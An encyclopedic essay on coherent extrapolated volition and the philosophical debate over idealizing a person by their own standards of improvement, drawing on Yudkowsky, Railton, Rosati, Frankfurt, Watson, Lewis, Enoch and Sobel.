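# Idealizing people by their own standards of improvement, and the regress this invites

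## Extrapolated volition and the charge that it replaces the person

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. An AI with this goal would act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were closer to the people they wish to be, even where this differs from what they now ask for. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Philosophers were already debating the similar idea that a person's good depends on what an improved version of that person would want. They had seen that if the improvements go far enough, the improved person may be so unlike the original that it is hard to see why the original should care what the improved one wants. One remedy is to let people's own ideas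 of improvement govern the changes, which raises the question of whether those ideas need improving too.

### Decisions and volitions

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls what a person now chooses or asks for their decision, and what they would want after certain corrections their volition. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would want box B if his false belief about the diamond's location were corrected.

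Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. On this view, someone who knew this and still gave him box A would not be helping, because Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had picked box B. To conclude that Fred "really" wants box B, a helper has to imagine a Fred who knows what is in the boxes and ask what that Fred would choose. Working out what a person would want if they were different in specified ways is called extrapolation, and the specified set of changes is an idealization procedure. The step is easy to miss in this example because the imagined Fred is so similar to the real one.

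To make the step obvious, Yudkowsky then recasts Fred as a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition implies about the code of a benevolent AI. To answer, Fred would have to learn whole disciplines, acquire new skills, settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Even a crash course would take years, and chance events along the way would lead to different Freds, who would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky himself asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of these future Freds, who would have given up so many of the beliefs he grew up with.

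Yudkowsky calls the gap "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to them. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people who help their friends should keep to short distances, because humans extrapolate unreliably and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their supposed good. He does not apply this limit to a superintelligent AI.

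### The 2004 definition

Yudkowsky proposed that the first process running in such an AI, its "initial dynamic", should carry out the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. He defines this, in what he calls poetic terms, as our wish under a series of conditions:

- "if we knew more": the extrapolation replaces false beliefs with true ones, as it does for Fred and the diamond.
- "thought faster": people get more time and more mental power, so that someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see and prefer a simpler way.
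- "were more the people we wished we were": the extrapolation takes account of the changes that people would make to themselves if they could.
- "had grown up farther together": it models people developing in one another's company, since nobody's views form in isolation.
- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI leaves the options open and waits for people to decide.
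- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI looks for agreement among extrapolated people and weighs the strength of their wishes, so that a firm preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one of 60%.
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires and traits count that the person would want to count.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

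Yudkowsky meant the initial dynamic to find out what arrangement people would want, which might not be CEV.

A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on a reference site about AI alignment, gives three directions in which to extrapolate a single person: more knowledge of the facts, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. Agreement between people matters only at a later stage. If nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but they would still differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and leave the choice of toppings alone. Most public argument about CEV is about this later stage, and whether billions of people would agree on anything. The problem of replacing the person arises earlier, when each individual is extrapolated, so it would exist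 even if there were only one person in the world.

### Ideal advisors

The philosophical versions start from the observation that ordinary desires can change as people become better informed. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty man who would no longer want to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison. It seems obvious that this change would be for the better.

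Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a problem with defining what is good for a person as what they would want once fully informed. A labourer with little schooling, for example, might have a fully informed counterpart who has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving hard theorems. The counterpart would like to spend the day on a difficult problem, but this has very little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

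Peter Railton, in papers of 1986, avoided the result by changing the question put to the informed self. On his account, as Shemmer quotes it, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors of reasoning. The informed self now advises the actual person instead of saying what it would like for itself, so it can recognize that theorem-proving is no use to someone who has never studied mathematics. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called the figure at the centre of such theories the "Ideal Advisor".

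Ideal advisor theories belong to a wider family, idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of them would value it. On this view, the idealized person's attitudes make things valuable for the original, so it matters a great deal whose attitudes they are. If values instead existed independently of anyone's attitudes, and well-informed people were simply good at detecting them, it would hardly matter whether the informed person was the same as the original.

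Railton and his critics wanted to say what a person's good consists in, and such an account can be true even if nobody could ever work out its verdicts. Yudkowsky wanted to build an initial dynamic that was "well-defined in an engineering sense" and good enough to start from, and he expected it to contain mistakes that it would later correct. The two projects are not completely separate, since Arbital pairs CEV with a theory of what "right" means. Still, some objections to the philosophical accounts have less force against Yudkowsky's project. If full information is more than any mind could hold, that is a serious problem for a definition of the good, but an engineer can settle for an approximation. The charge of replacement applies to both projects, because an approximation to a stranger's wishes doesn't help Fred either.

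### The charge in premises

Yudkowsky concedes that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's volition does not make it one. One could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and read his wishes off the waving leaves. The critic's worry is that respectable procedures, which add knowledge and remove errors, might end up doing by degrees what the potted plant does at a stroke. Stated in full, the replacement charge runs as follows:

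1. Extrapolation changes what a person cares about.
2. Enough change of this kind yields someone whose concerns differ from the original's.
3. The wishes of someone with different concerns have no authority over the original; that is, they give the original no reason to go along with them.
4. So acting on the extrapolated person's wishes does not serve the original.

The argument does not apply to the diamond case, because premise 1 is false of Fred. Learning where the diamond is changes which box he asks for but not what he cares about. A defender of CEV might hope that all extrapolation is like this, adding new facts without changing the person's concerns.

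Rosati's paper gives the best reason to doubt it. She begins with choices between whole lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, and points out that we would become different persons, with different loves and hates, depending on which we chose. Kurt Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, describes two arguments she builds on this. The first is that fully grasping one's options takes emotional capacities as well as facts. Consider a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To comprehend the discomfort she causes, her advisor must be able to empathize with the friends, an ability she may lack. The friends' feelings then matter to the advisor in a way they do not matter to her, so it has its own perspective and is no longer a better-informed copy of her.

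Rosati holds that a woman's own good must connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what this empathetic person wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want him to. The analogy is a little unfair to the advisor, because empathy reveals something true about the friends, while a taste for chocolate wouldn't reveal anything about the chocolate-hater's situation. But the woman may accept that her remarks hurt people and remain unmoved, and then it is hard to say what mistake she has made by her own standards.

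Rosati's second argument is that a fully informed advisor may be impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating either one leaves a person's tastes as they were. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because each cultivates sensibilities that the other stifles, and a normal person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either. An advisor who fully appreciated both would have to be so changeable that no settled personality remained to prefer one to the other. Shemmer, who finds a similar argument in David Sobel's 1994 work, thinks that it succeeds. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. The replacement charge does not depend on the advisor being impossible. If the advisor has a perspective from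 which to prefer one life, the original person can ask why that perspective should count. If the advisor has no such perspective, it cannot advise the person which life to choose.

Railton's advisor is supposed to allow for differences between the informed self and the actual self. An informed self who has learned to love expensive wine need not recommend it to an actual self who could not taste the difference. Shemmer asks by what standard the advisor makes this adjustment. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that does not show that doing so would be good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an informed self wants leisure for itself and hard labour for the actual self, we should suspect ill will before concluding that hard labour is good for the actual self. Being asked for advice does not by itself give the informed self the right sort of concern, and stipulating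 that it is benevolent would presuppose what the theory was supposed to explain, since benevolence means wanting what is good for someone.

Yudkowsky's own precaution was to give an extrapolated volition less influence the more distant it is, and to reduce that influence more for commands than for warnings. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we cannot understand, this is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, though it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The precaution would limit the damage from a bad extrapolation. Later in the same essay, however, he moves his rules about influence out of the initial dynamic, because they might make the dynamic too hard to correct. Distance is also an imperfect measure of how far extrapolation has replaced the person, because it mostly tracks how hard a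 volition is to explain, and a person's concerns can change in ways that are very easy to explain, as when somebody turns cruel.

The remaining premise is 3, which Rosati herself holds only with qualification. In a passage that Shemmer quotes, she writes that a person might protest that the fully informed person is "not really her". But Rosati does not require the two to be the same person in the ordinary sense. The informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us seek it. She doubts that full information preserves this link, because it alters a personality in so many ways that nobody could be sure it had not introduced traits the original person would find repugnant. Her objection is to uncontrolled change, so it leaves room for changes that the original person has some say in.

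People have views about how they should change. According to Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have personal ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that these ideals are also part of what motivates her. If he is right, the extrapolation starts from her idea of what would make her better, as well as from the desires she might condemn by that standard.

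According to the own-standards reply to the charge, an extrapolation is faithful to a person if that person's standards of improvement select the changes. These standards are the attitudes by which they judge whether a change to their beliefs, desires or character is for the better. The extrapolated person may then have quite different concerns and still speak with authority for the original, because the original's own standards selected the differences. The reply can accept premises 1 and 2 but denies premise 3.

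## What it means to improve by one's own standards

The own-standards reply can mean several different things, depending on what a person's standards are used to judge and at what point in the person's development they are used. These versions give different answers in cases that matter.

Suppose Anna loses her temper easily and wishes she didn't. She might judge only the resulting desire, in which case she would be glad to stop wanting to shout at her colleagues, however that came about. She might instead judge the change, including how it happens, and so welcome years of practice at staying calm but refuse a drug with the same effect. Or she might judge a whole procedure whose result she cannot foresee, as when she trusts whatever she would conclude about anger after a year of honest thought. She could approve of that procedure and still dislike its result, for example if it led her to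 regard her temper as a virtue.

Arbital gives a reason not to judge changes in values by their results alone. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with the results they favoured, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Letting values change at random would be no better. Asking what people will think in a thousand years would not help either, since by then they might have accidentally put themselves into a state of bliss while modifying their own brains. Arbital therefore looks for a criterion for valid directions of change, such as learning more facts. A person who judges changes this way can end up with values they would never have listed, which is the point of extrapolating their values, but they must approve a kind of change without having seen where it leads.

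People can also have standards they can't state. Yudkowsky considers the worry that most people are rotten, so their extrapolated wishes would be rotten too. He replies that anyone who worries about this is comparing people with a picture of something nicer, which itself came from a human mind. He wants extrapolation to work through the part of a person that reacts to an imagined outcome with "Yuck". On this view, people's verdicts on outcomes reveal their standards.

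If people's standards can be implicit in their reactions, it is easier to defend idealizing them by their own standards, because few people have a theory of self-improvement. But it also gives whoever does the extrapolating a lot of discretion. Suppose Anna says that a good manager never raises her voice, but she feels ashamed only when she has shouted at someone junior. Her standard might be to never shout at anyone, or only to never shout at junior people, and these would lead to different changes. An AI that chose the wrong one would be improving her by a standard she doesn't hold, while claiming it was hers.

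Some minds have no relevant standards. Yudkowsky points out that parents, not six-month-olds, have the idea that infants should grow into human adults. Extrapolating an infant purely from its own psychology might turn it into something no parent would want. The own-standards reply gives no guidance for infants, and only partial guidance for an adult who has not decided what sort of person to be.

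### Three kinds of approval

To keep the possible judges apart, we can write a person's state at a given moment as a pair, P = (V, S), where V is what the person values and S is their standards of improvement. The same attitude can appear in both, since Anna wants to be calm and also uses calmness as a standard for judging improvement. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020), which concerns AI systems that learn their values, gives the reason for listing standards separately. If a system has to judge one supposedly final value against another, it seems to need a further standard in the background, which S represents here.

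A change c takes a state P = (V, S) to a new state (V′, S′). Most of the difficulties arise because c can alter the standards as well as the values. A person in state P approves c if it is a change for the better by the standards in S, and rejects it if it is a change for the worse. If those standards don't address c or conflict about it, the person neither approves nor rejects it. The person must judge an accurate description of c, including its effects on them, because a flattering description can lead people to approve changes they would otherwise reject. This condition assumes they have information they may lack, so even the basic definition idealizes them a little.

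An extrapolation is then a path of states, P₀ → P₁ → … → Pₙ, in which P₀ is the actual person, Pₙ is the extrapolated person, and each change cᵢ leads from Pᵢ₋₁ to Pᵢ. The path can have any of the following kinds of approval:

- **Stepwise approval:** for every i from 1 to n, Pᵢ₋₁ approves cᵢ. Each change has the approval of the person as they are just before it.
- **End-to-end approval:** P₀ approves the whole path c₁, …, cₙ and also the person Pₙ at its end.
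- **After-the-fact approval:** Pₙ approves the path that produced them.

When a path has only one step, P₀ is the judge in both stepwise and end-to-end approval, so the two will usually agree. On a longer path, earlier steps have already changed every stepwise judge after P₀, so P₀ might not approve of the whole path even if each step was approved.

The 2004 essay uses all three ideas to answer different problems. Stepwise approval appears when a correspondent suggests relying on what people would want once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky asks how an AI could know what counts as wiser, if not from the person's own judgment of wisdom. He says the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". He proposes asking which definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then which definition that wiser self would choose, and so on, keeping track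 of the growing distance from where you started.

He raises the question of end-to-end approval by asking whether the programmers should look at the outcome before they set the AI irrevocably in motion. He replies, "should the past have a veto over the future?" If Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thinks something about any good future is guaranteed to horrify people now. A strict requirement of end-to-end approval would therefore block some real improvements. He still considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and give a single yes or no. These passages concern humanity and its representatives, but the same difficulty arises for one person whose younger self would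 be appalled by the older one.

The after-the-fact view appears in a remark about correcting mistakes: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Here, later disapproval counts against a change. Treating later approval as enough to justify a change is different, because it would permit any change that left people pleased with it. People often rely on later approval in their own lives, as when someone decides to move abroad because they will be glad they did. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines this pattern and the significance of future desires.

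### The self-referring clauses

The 2004 definition appeals to people's wishes about their own extrapolation in three of its clauses. They sound alike, but they do different jobs.

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" adds to the extrapolation the changes people wish for in themselves. The AI models a Fred who hates less, for example, and sees what else becomes different about him. Yudkowsky uses "humane" for what we, being human, wish we were, and wants the extrapolation to include that aspiration. Changing one trait can change a great deal else. In his example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, hundreds or millions of their other decisions may depend on the answer.

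The condition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" determines which desires count. A desire can remain part of the modelled person without affecting the result. Yudkowsky places this step early in the order of evaluation, so the AI would consider "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it considered what sort of AI Fred's volition favours.

The difference between removing a desire and disregarding it matters for a painter who wishes she did not envy a rival. If the AI removes her envy, it models a woman who may have lost interest in painting, because envy drove her to the studio every morning. If the AI disregards the envy, it ignores her wish to see the rival fail but keeps her ambition. She could reasonably want the AI to disregard her envy but not to remove it.

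"Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite itself, which makes the other clauses provisional. People might decide that they don't want their traits improved in this way, or don't want to be extrapolated at all. In the notation, the first of these clauses determines the changes, the second determines which parts of V count, and the third lets people judge the rule that generates the path.

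None of this settles whose wishes are meant. Fred's question is in the present tense, but the accompanying explanation refers to the desires you "would want" your volition to take into account. Yudkowsky also writes that we may want things we don't want to want, or things we wouldn't want to want "if we knew more, thought faster". In the first case, people fall short of standards they already have, and in the second, of standards they would have after some improvement. He wants the extrapolation to allow for both, but the clauses don't specify which should prevail when they conflict.

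The later restatement of CEV drops the word "wished" and calls for more self-knowledge and better self-control. Arbital admits that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. Self-control improves a man if his scruples come to control his hatred, but he would be just as well organized, and much more dangerous, if his hatred came to control his scruples. Someone still has to say which of these is the improvement, a question the 2004 wording at least left to the person's own wish.

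### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky's main example of a wish to be better is again about Fred and has two versions. In the first, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred. This version is easy because Fred already disowns the desire.

In the second version, Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. Someone who could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. They would also find that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and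 counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would treat Fred's predictable regret much as we treat his regret at opening the wrong box.

Fred's V₀ includes killing Steve, and his S₀ includes the hope to be free of hatred. Let c be the change that reduces the hatred. Fred approves of c beforehand, by S₀, and again afterwards, when he looks back in horror. All the kinds of approval agree, which is one reason the example is so persuasive.

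But the agreement depends on how one describes c to Fred. If someone asks whether he would like to hate less, he will say yes. If they ask whether he would like to lose his resolve to stop a man who hurts people, he may well say no, because he sincerely believes that this resolve is why he wants Steve dead. To reject the plan by his own standards, he has to accept a diagnosis of his motives that he would at first deny. In a milder case from Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, but would change their mind if they saw a printout of their emotions and found bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. The own-standards reply is strongest in cases like these, where the person has the right values but is wrong about whether their motives meet them.

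Fred's ideal involves celestial beings, which don't exist. Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's desire to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that they were a myth. Suppose instead that the desire would fade once he learned this. An AI that reduced his hatred first would get a Fred who is horrified by the plan, while an AI that corrected the myth first might get a Fred who no longer minds hating people. The stipulation rules this out by requiring that Fred's standard survive better information, which already goes beyond taking his standards as they are.

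### A novel that turns altruists into egoists

The judges that agree about Fred give different verdicts in a thought experiment from the debate about idealizing subjectivism. In it, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists, people who care only about their own interests. Maria is an altruist who learns that the novel would do the same to her.

Maria's present values, V₀, include the welfare of other people, and by her present standards, S₀, a change that made her stop caring about them would be for the worse. Reading the novel is the change c. Afterwards her values, V₁, are her own comfort and success, and by her new standards, S₁, a change that frees someone from the demands of others is for the better. The present Maria rejects c, so it has neither stepwise nor end-to-end approval, but the later Maria approves of it. Neither needs to be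 mistaken about any ordinary fact, and if idealizing subjectivism is true, no independent truth about value could settle which of them is right.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion page that treats extrapolation as an account of what "right" means, uses conditions that we would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that merely change our minds. Such conditions easily exclude a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain of anyone who looks at it. They don't settle the case of the novel, since the altruist would set conditions that exclude it and the egoist would set conditions that admit it, so the answer depends on who "we" are.

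The same page gives a reason for not asking the egoist. Suppose someone offers you a pill that would make you think it right to murder children. On Arbital's account, what is right for a person at a given moment is fixed by extrapolating the mind they have at that moment, so the pill would not make the murders right. It would only make you want something other than what is right. Judging the pill by after-the-fact approval gives the wrong answer because the pill, like the novel, gives you the standards by which you then approve of the change.

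The later Maria's approval also can't answer the replacement charge, because the charge is that she may be someone else. The own-standards reply therefore needs approval that traces back to S₀. End-to-end approval traces back directly. Stepwise approval does so indirectly, since the standards used to judge a later step may be new, but the person acquired them through changes approved under earlier standards. The reply is then that an extrapolation from P₀ to Pₙ is faithful if its changes have stepwise or end-to-end approval. Both versions start from S₀, but they can give different verdicts on a long path.

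Even this doesn't always protect Maria's altruism. The pill case shows that she can't make egoism right by becoming an egoist, but it doesn't show whether a correct extrapolation of her present mind would include reading the book. She may also believe that nobody should avoid a truthful book for fear of changing their mind. Then reading it meets her standard for procedures but fails her standard for results, so S₀ is divided. If she had only the standard for procedures, she would have approved of becoming an egoist, and the change would count as faithful under the reply. The reply protects what she cares about only to the extent that her standards do. It also protects an egoist in the same way from a truthful novel that would make him kind.

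### What could select the procedure

Maria's case depends on whether the idealization procedure includes reading the novel, so something has to select the procedure. The debate about idealizing subjectivism includes three possible sources. The procedure might be independent of the person's attitudes, so that everyone undergoes the same changes whatever they think of them. It might come from the person's actual attitudes, as when Maria's present standards exclude the novel. Or it might come from their idealized attitudes, the ones they would have after some improvement, but then something has to select that improvement too. The own-standards reply can use either of the last two sources. The reply would be unnecessary if the first worked, because a procedure that was correct for everyone would not need anyone's approval.

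Full information is the most plausible candidate for the first source, but it does not by itself determine a procedure. One problem is that it doesn't specify the order in which a person should learn the facts. If Maria reads the novel before she spends a year working in a hospital, she may become a different person than if she had worked in the hospital first, even if she would end up knowing the same facts either way.

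Another problem is that facts alone don't resolve every conflict between a person's values. Someone may feel torn between a simple moral principle and a strong intuition that the principle gets a particular case wrong. They can learn everything about the case and still have to decide how much weight to give to simplicity. If a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, it is hard to see how they could do so from all of them.

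The novel raises the same problem. A fully informed Maria would know every sentence in it and know that reading it turns altruists into egoists. She would still have to decide whether these readers have learned something or lost something, and she would have to decide by her own standards, either as they are now or as they would be after some improvement.

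## Why a person's standards should outrank their other wishes

Maria's standards are only some of her attitudes. To decide whether her extrapolation includes the novel, they need some authority over the other things she wants. Another case from the debate about idealizing subjectivism shows how unclear the source of that authority is. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, but she wishes she didn't. Most people would expect an extrapolation of Harriet to leave the desire out. But she has both attitudes now, and an extrapolation that kept the desire and dropped the wish to be rid of it would end the conflict just as well, and might leave her perfectly content.

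We may side with Harriet's scruple because malice is bad, but under the own-standards reply her own attitudes select the changes, so an AI that sided with the scruple because it is kinder would be using somebody else's standards. The scruple may not be the stronger attitude either, since Harriet may think about her co-worker's downfall every day and regret it only once a week. In the notation of the previous section, her malice belongs to V₀ and her wish to be rid of it belongs to S₀. The notation specifies that S₀ is used to judge changes, but it doesn't justify using S₀ that way.

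### Desires about desires

The best-known account of attitudes like Harriet's wish is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The paper is about what makes a will free and what distinguishes persons from other creatures, rather than what is good for anyone. In a passage reproduced in teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt grants that other animals have desires and make choices, and that some may even deliberate. But he thinks only humans seem able to form desires about their own desires.

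In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is whichever desire produces action. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. Someone with no second-order volitions, who doesn't care which desires move them, is a "wanton".

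Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts. One addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain from taking it, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. A wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which wins. On this view, Harriet's scruple outranks her malice because the scruple is how she takes a side among her desires. Without it, she would be like the wanton addict, with desires but no view about them.

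It is hard to say why the side Harriet takes through a second-order desire is her own. Suppose her scruple has authority because she endorses it, meaning that she wants to have it. Then its authority depends on a third-order desire, and we can ask whether she endorses that one. If every endorsement needs another behind it, the series never ends, and few people have even a fourth-order desire. If the series stops at a desire she does not endorse, then a desire can have authority without endorsement, and we no longer know why her malice lacked authority.

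Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. Such a commitment, he wrote, "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question about them remains open.

### Wanting and valuing

Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) by asking what gives higher-order volitions any special relation to "oneself". He finds it unhelpful to answer that one makes a decisive commitment, if this only means that "an interminable ascent to higher orders is not going to be permitted", since stopping the ascent this way would be arbitrary (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). He also objected that second-order desires are themselves simply desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders.

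A small change to Harriet's case supports him. Suppose she wishes she did not want her co-worker to suffer, but only because the thought keeps her awake at night. This is still a second-order desire, but it has no more authority over her malice than her wish for a better mattress. A sleeping pill would give her what she really wants, and so might the co-worker's dismissal. So the original scruple cannot get its authority just from being a desire about a desire. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) cites a similar complaint by Michael Smith, who argues that theories that base reasons on desires have no rationale for appealing to second-order desires instead of whichever desire is stronger.

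Watson instead distinguished what people value from what they merely want. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player does not think that injuring his opponent would be good in any way, so the urge does not compete with the things he values. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson thought that a person's will is free to the extent that they can make their desires agree with their values, and that second-order desires are irrelevant.

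On Watson's account, Harriet's scruple has authority if it expresses a judgment, such as that another person's misery is not worth wanting. The sleepless Harriet makes no such judgment about her malice and only finds it inconvenient. Watson's account also fits the definition of standards of improvement as attitudes by which people judge changes to themselves, since a person could have many second-order desires that play no part in those judgments.

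Watson's view has its own difficulties. The MIT notes ask what valuing something is, if it isn't desiring it, and add that Watson later acknowledged that people may freely act on desires for things they do not value as best, because those things are fun or thrilling or because they love doing them. A woman might judge that her evenings would be better spent reading but still love to dance. If an AI extrapolated her into someone with no interest in dancing because she had never approved of it on reflection, it would have removed a part of her that her judgments don't capture.

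Some subjectivists would also object to making judgments the source of value. Chocolate ice cream seems better than vanilla for someone because they like it more, and believing it is better seems to add nothing. But the own-standards reply is compatible with this. It uses a person's judgments to select changes, and their likes and dislikes can still determine what is good for them after those changes.

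### Lewis on desiring to desire

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. The MIT notes point out that this would bring Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts back together, since the attitudes Watson contrasted with desires would turn out to be second-order desires.

Lewis's argument for moving beyond first-order desire again uses the example of an addict. A thoughtful addict may crave his high and hate himself for craving it. He wants the high but does not want to want it, so it would be odd to say that he values it. Valuing therefore cannot be the same as ordinary wanting, and the next candidate is second-order desire, or what a person wants to want.

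There is also a reason not to identify valuing with a desire above the second order. People sometimes fall short of the values they would like to have, and an account of valuing has to allow for this. Take a lawyer who values winning and wishes he valued his family life more. If valuing is second-order desire, he wants to want to win, and he has a third-order wish that his values were different. If valuing were third-order desire, his wish to value family life would already amount to valuing it, and he would have nothing left to wish for.

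Stopping at the second order therefore isn't arbitrary in the way Watson complained of, but the sleepless Harriet remains a problem. She desires not to desire her co-worker's suffering, but we can't infer from this what she values. A defender of Lewis's proposal could count only the second-order desires that people have for their own sake, which would exclude hers. The original Harriet's desire would count, provided she would still want to be rid of her malice if it had no bad effects on her. That seems a fair test of whether an attitude is a standard of improvement, but it doesn't yet explain why attitudes that pass should outrank the rest, since Harriet may also want her co-worker's suffering for its own sake.

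### When it is reasonable to stop asking

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded, as Peeters reports, that his earlier account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". His new explanation compares such commitment to arithmetic. Someone who has worked out a sum can check it, then check the check, and so on without end. Yet people stop, and they usually have a reason. They may be confident that another calculation would give the same result, or they may think that more checking would not be worth the effort.

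A regress of commitments can end in the same way. On the 1987 account, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Harriet needs only to have considered the matter and to have no reason to expect a different answer if she considered it again. She does not need an actual third-order desire to support her scruple, or a fourth-order desire to support the third.

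This answers the charge that any stopping place is arbitrary, but it doesn't give standards the authority we were looking for. Another woman might review her malice just as carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and have no reason to expect a change of heart. Her commitment to malice would pass Frankfurt's test as easily as Harriet's opposition to it, because the test picks out settled attitudes regardless of what they favor.

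Harriet's case also differs from that of a sum. When several careful calculations agree, their agreement is evidence that the answer is correct, because the numbers have a total whether or not anyone adds them up. If no truth about value exists apart from people's attitudes, Harriet's repeated verdicts against her malice can't be evidence of such a truth. They are still evidence of what her standards are. A verdict she would give repeatedly is better evidence of her standards than one she gives on a single bad afternoon, and the own-standards reply can't be applied to her until we know what those standards are.

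### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) starts from the difference between the two kinds of checking and raises a more general objection. Sobel describes Enoch's example of a person who tells the time by looking at a watch. It makes sense to improve this procedure by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Suppose instead that the watch's reading determined the time. Then, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and there would be no point in charging the battery.

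Against idealizing subjectivism, the argument runs as follows:

1. A theory that relies on people's responses under improved conditions, and not on their actual responses, owes a reason for preferring the improved conditions.
2. The natural reason is that people in improved conditions more reliably track facts that are independent of their responses.
3. According to idealizing subjectivism, there are no independent facts about what is valuable for a person, because the person's attitudes create value.
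4. So idealizing subjectivism cannot give the natural reason.
5. No other reason is both adequate and compatible with subjectivism.
6. So idealizing subjectivism has no good reason to idealize.

Enoch supports premise 5 by going through the other reasons for idealizing in the literature. One is that idealized attitudes give more plausible verdicts about cases. He grants this for the sake of argument but replies that many theories could be made to fit the same verdicts, so a good fit is not enough. Another, which Lewis suggested, is that we already idealize in ordinary life, as when we try to imagine an option more vividly before deciding whether it would be good for us. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that people believe, perhaps falsely, in independent values and are trying to detect them.

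Enoch concedes that his argument does no damage to a subjectivist who admits that ordinary thinking about value might contain this mistaken belief and proposes a replacement that keeps the useful parts. Sobel observes that this narrows Enoch's conclusion a good deal, because many prominent subjectivists offered their theories in that spirit. Extrapolated volition can be defended in the same way, since a goal for an AI need not match what ordinary speakers take for granted about value. But Yudkowsky still needs a reason for having the machine consult an improved Harriet rather than the actual one.

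### Sobel's answer and what it leaves out

Sobel rejects premise 5, using the example of a careful test of which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure that she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without any idea of which flavour she ought to prefer, and can even run the test double-blind. The test tracks what each flavour is like for her to eat, and her liking then settles which is best.

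Sobel similarly argues that information lets people respond to an option as it really is. One of his examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In a sense she does not want this marriage, because the one she imagines is happy. Desires based on an accurate understanding are more truly desires for their objects, and Sobel thinks this is reason enough for a subjectivist to give them priority.

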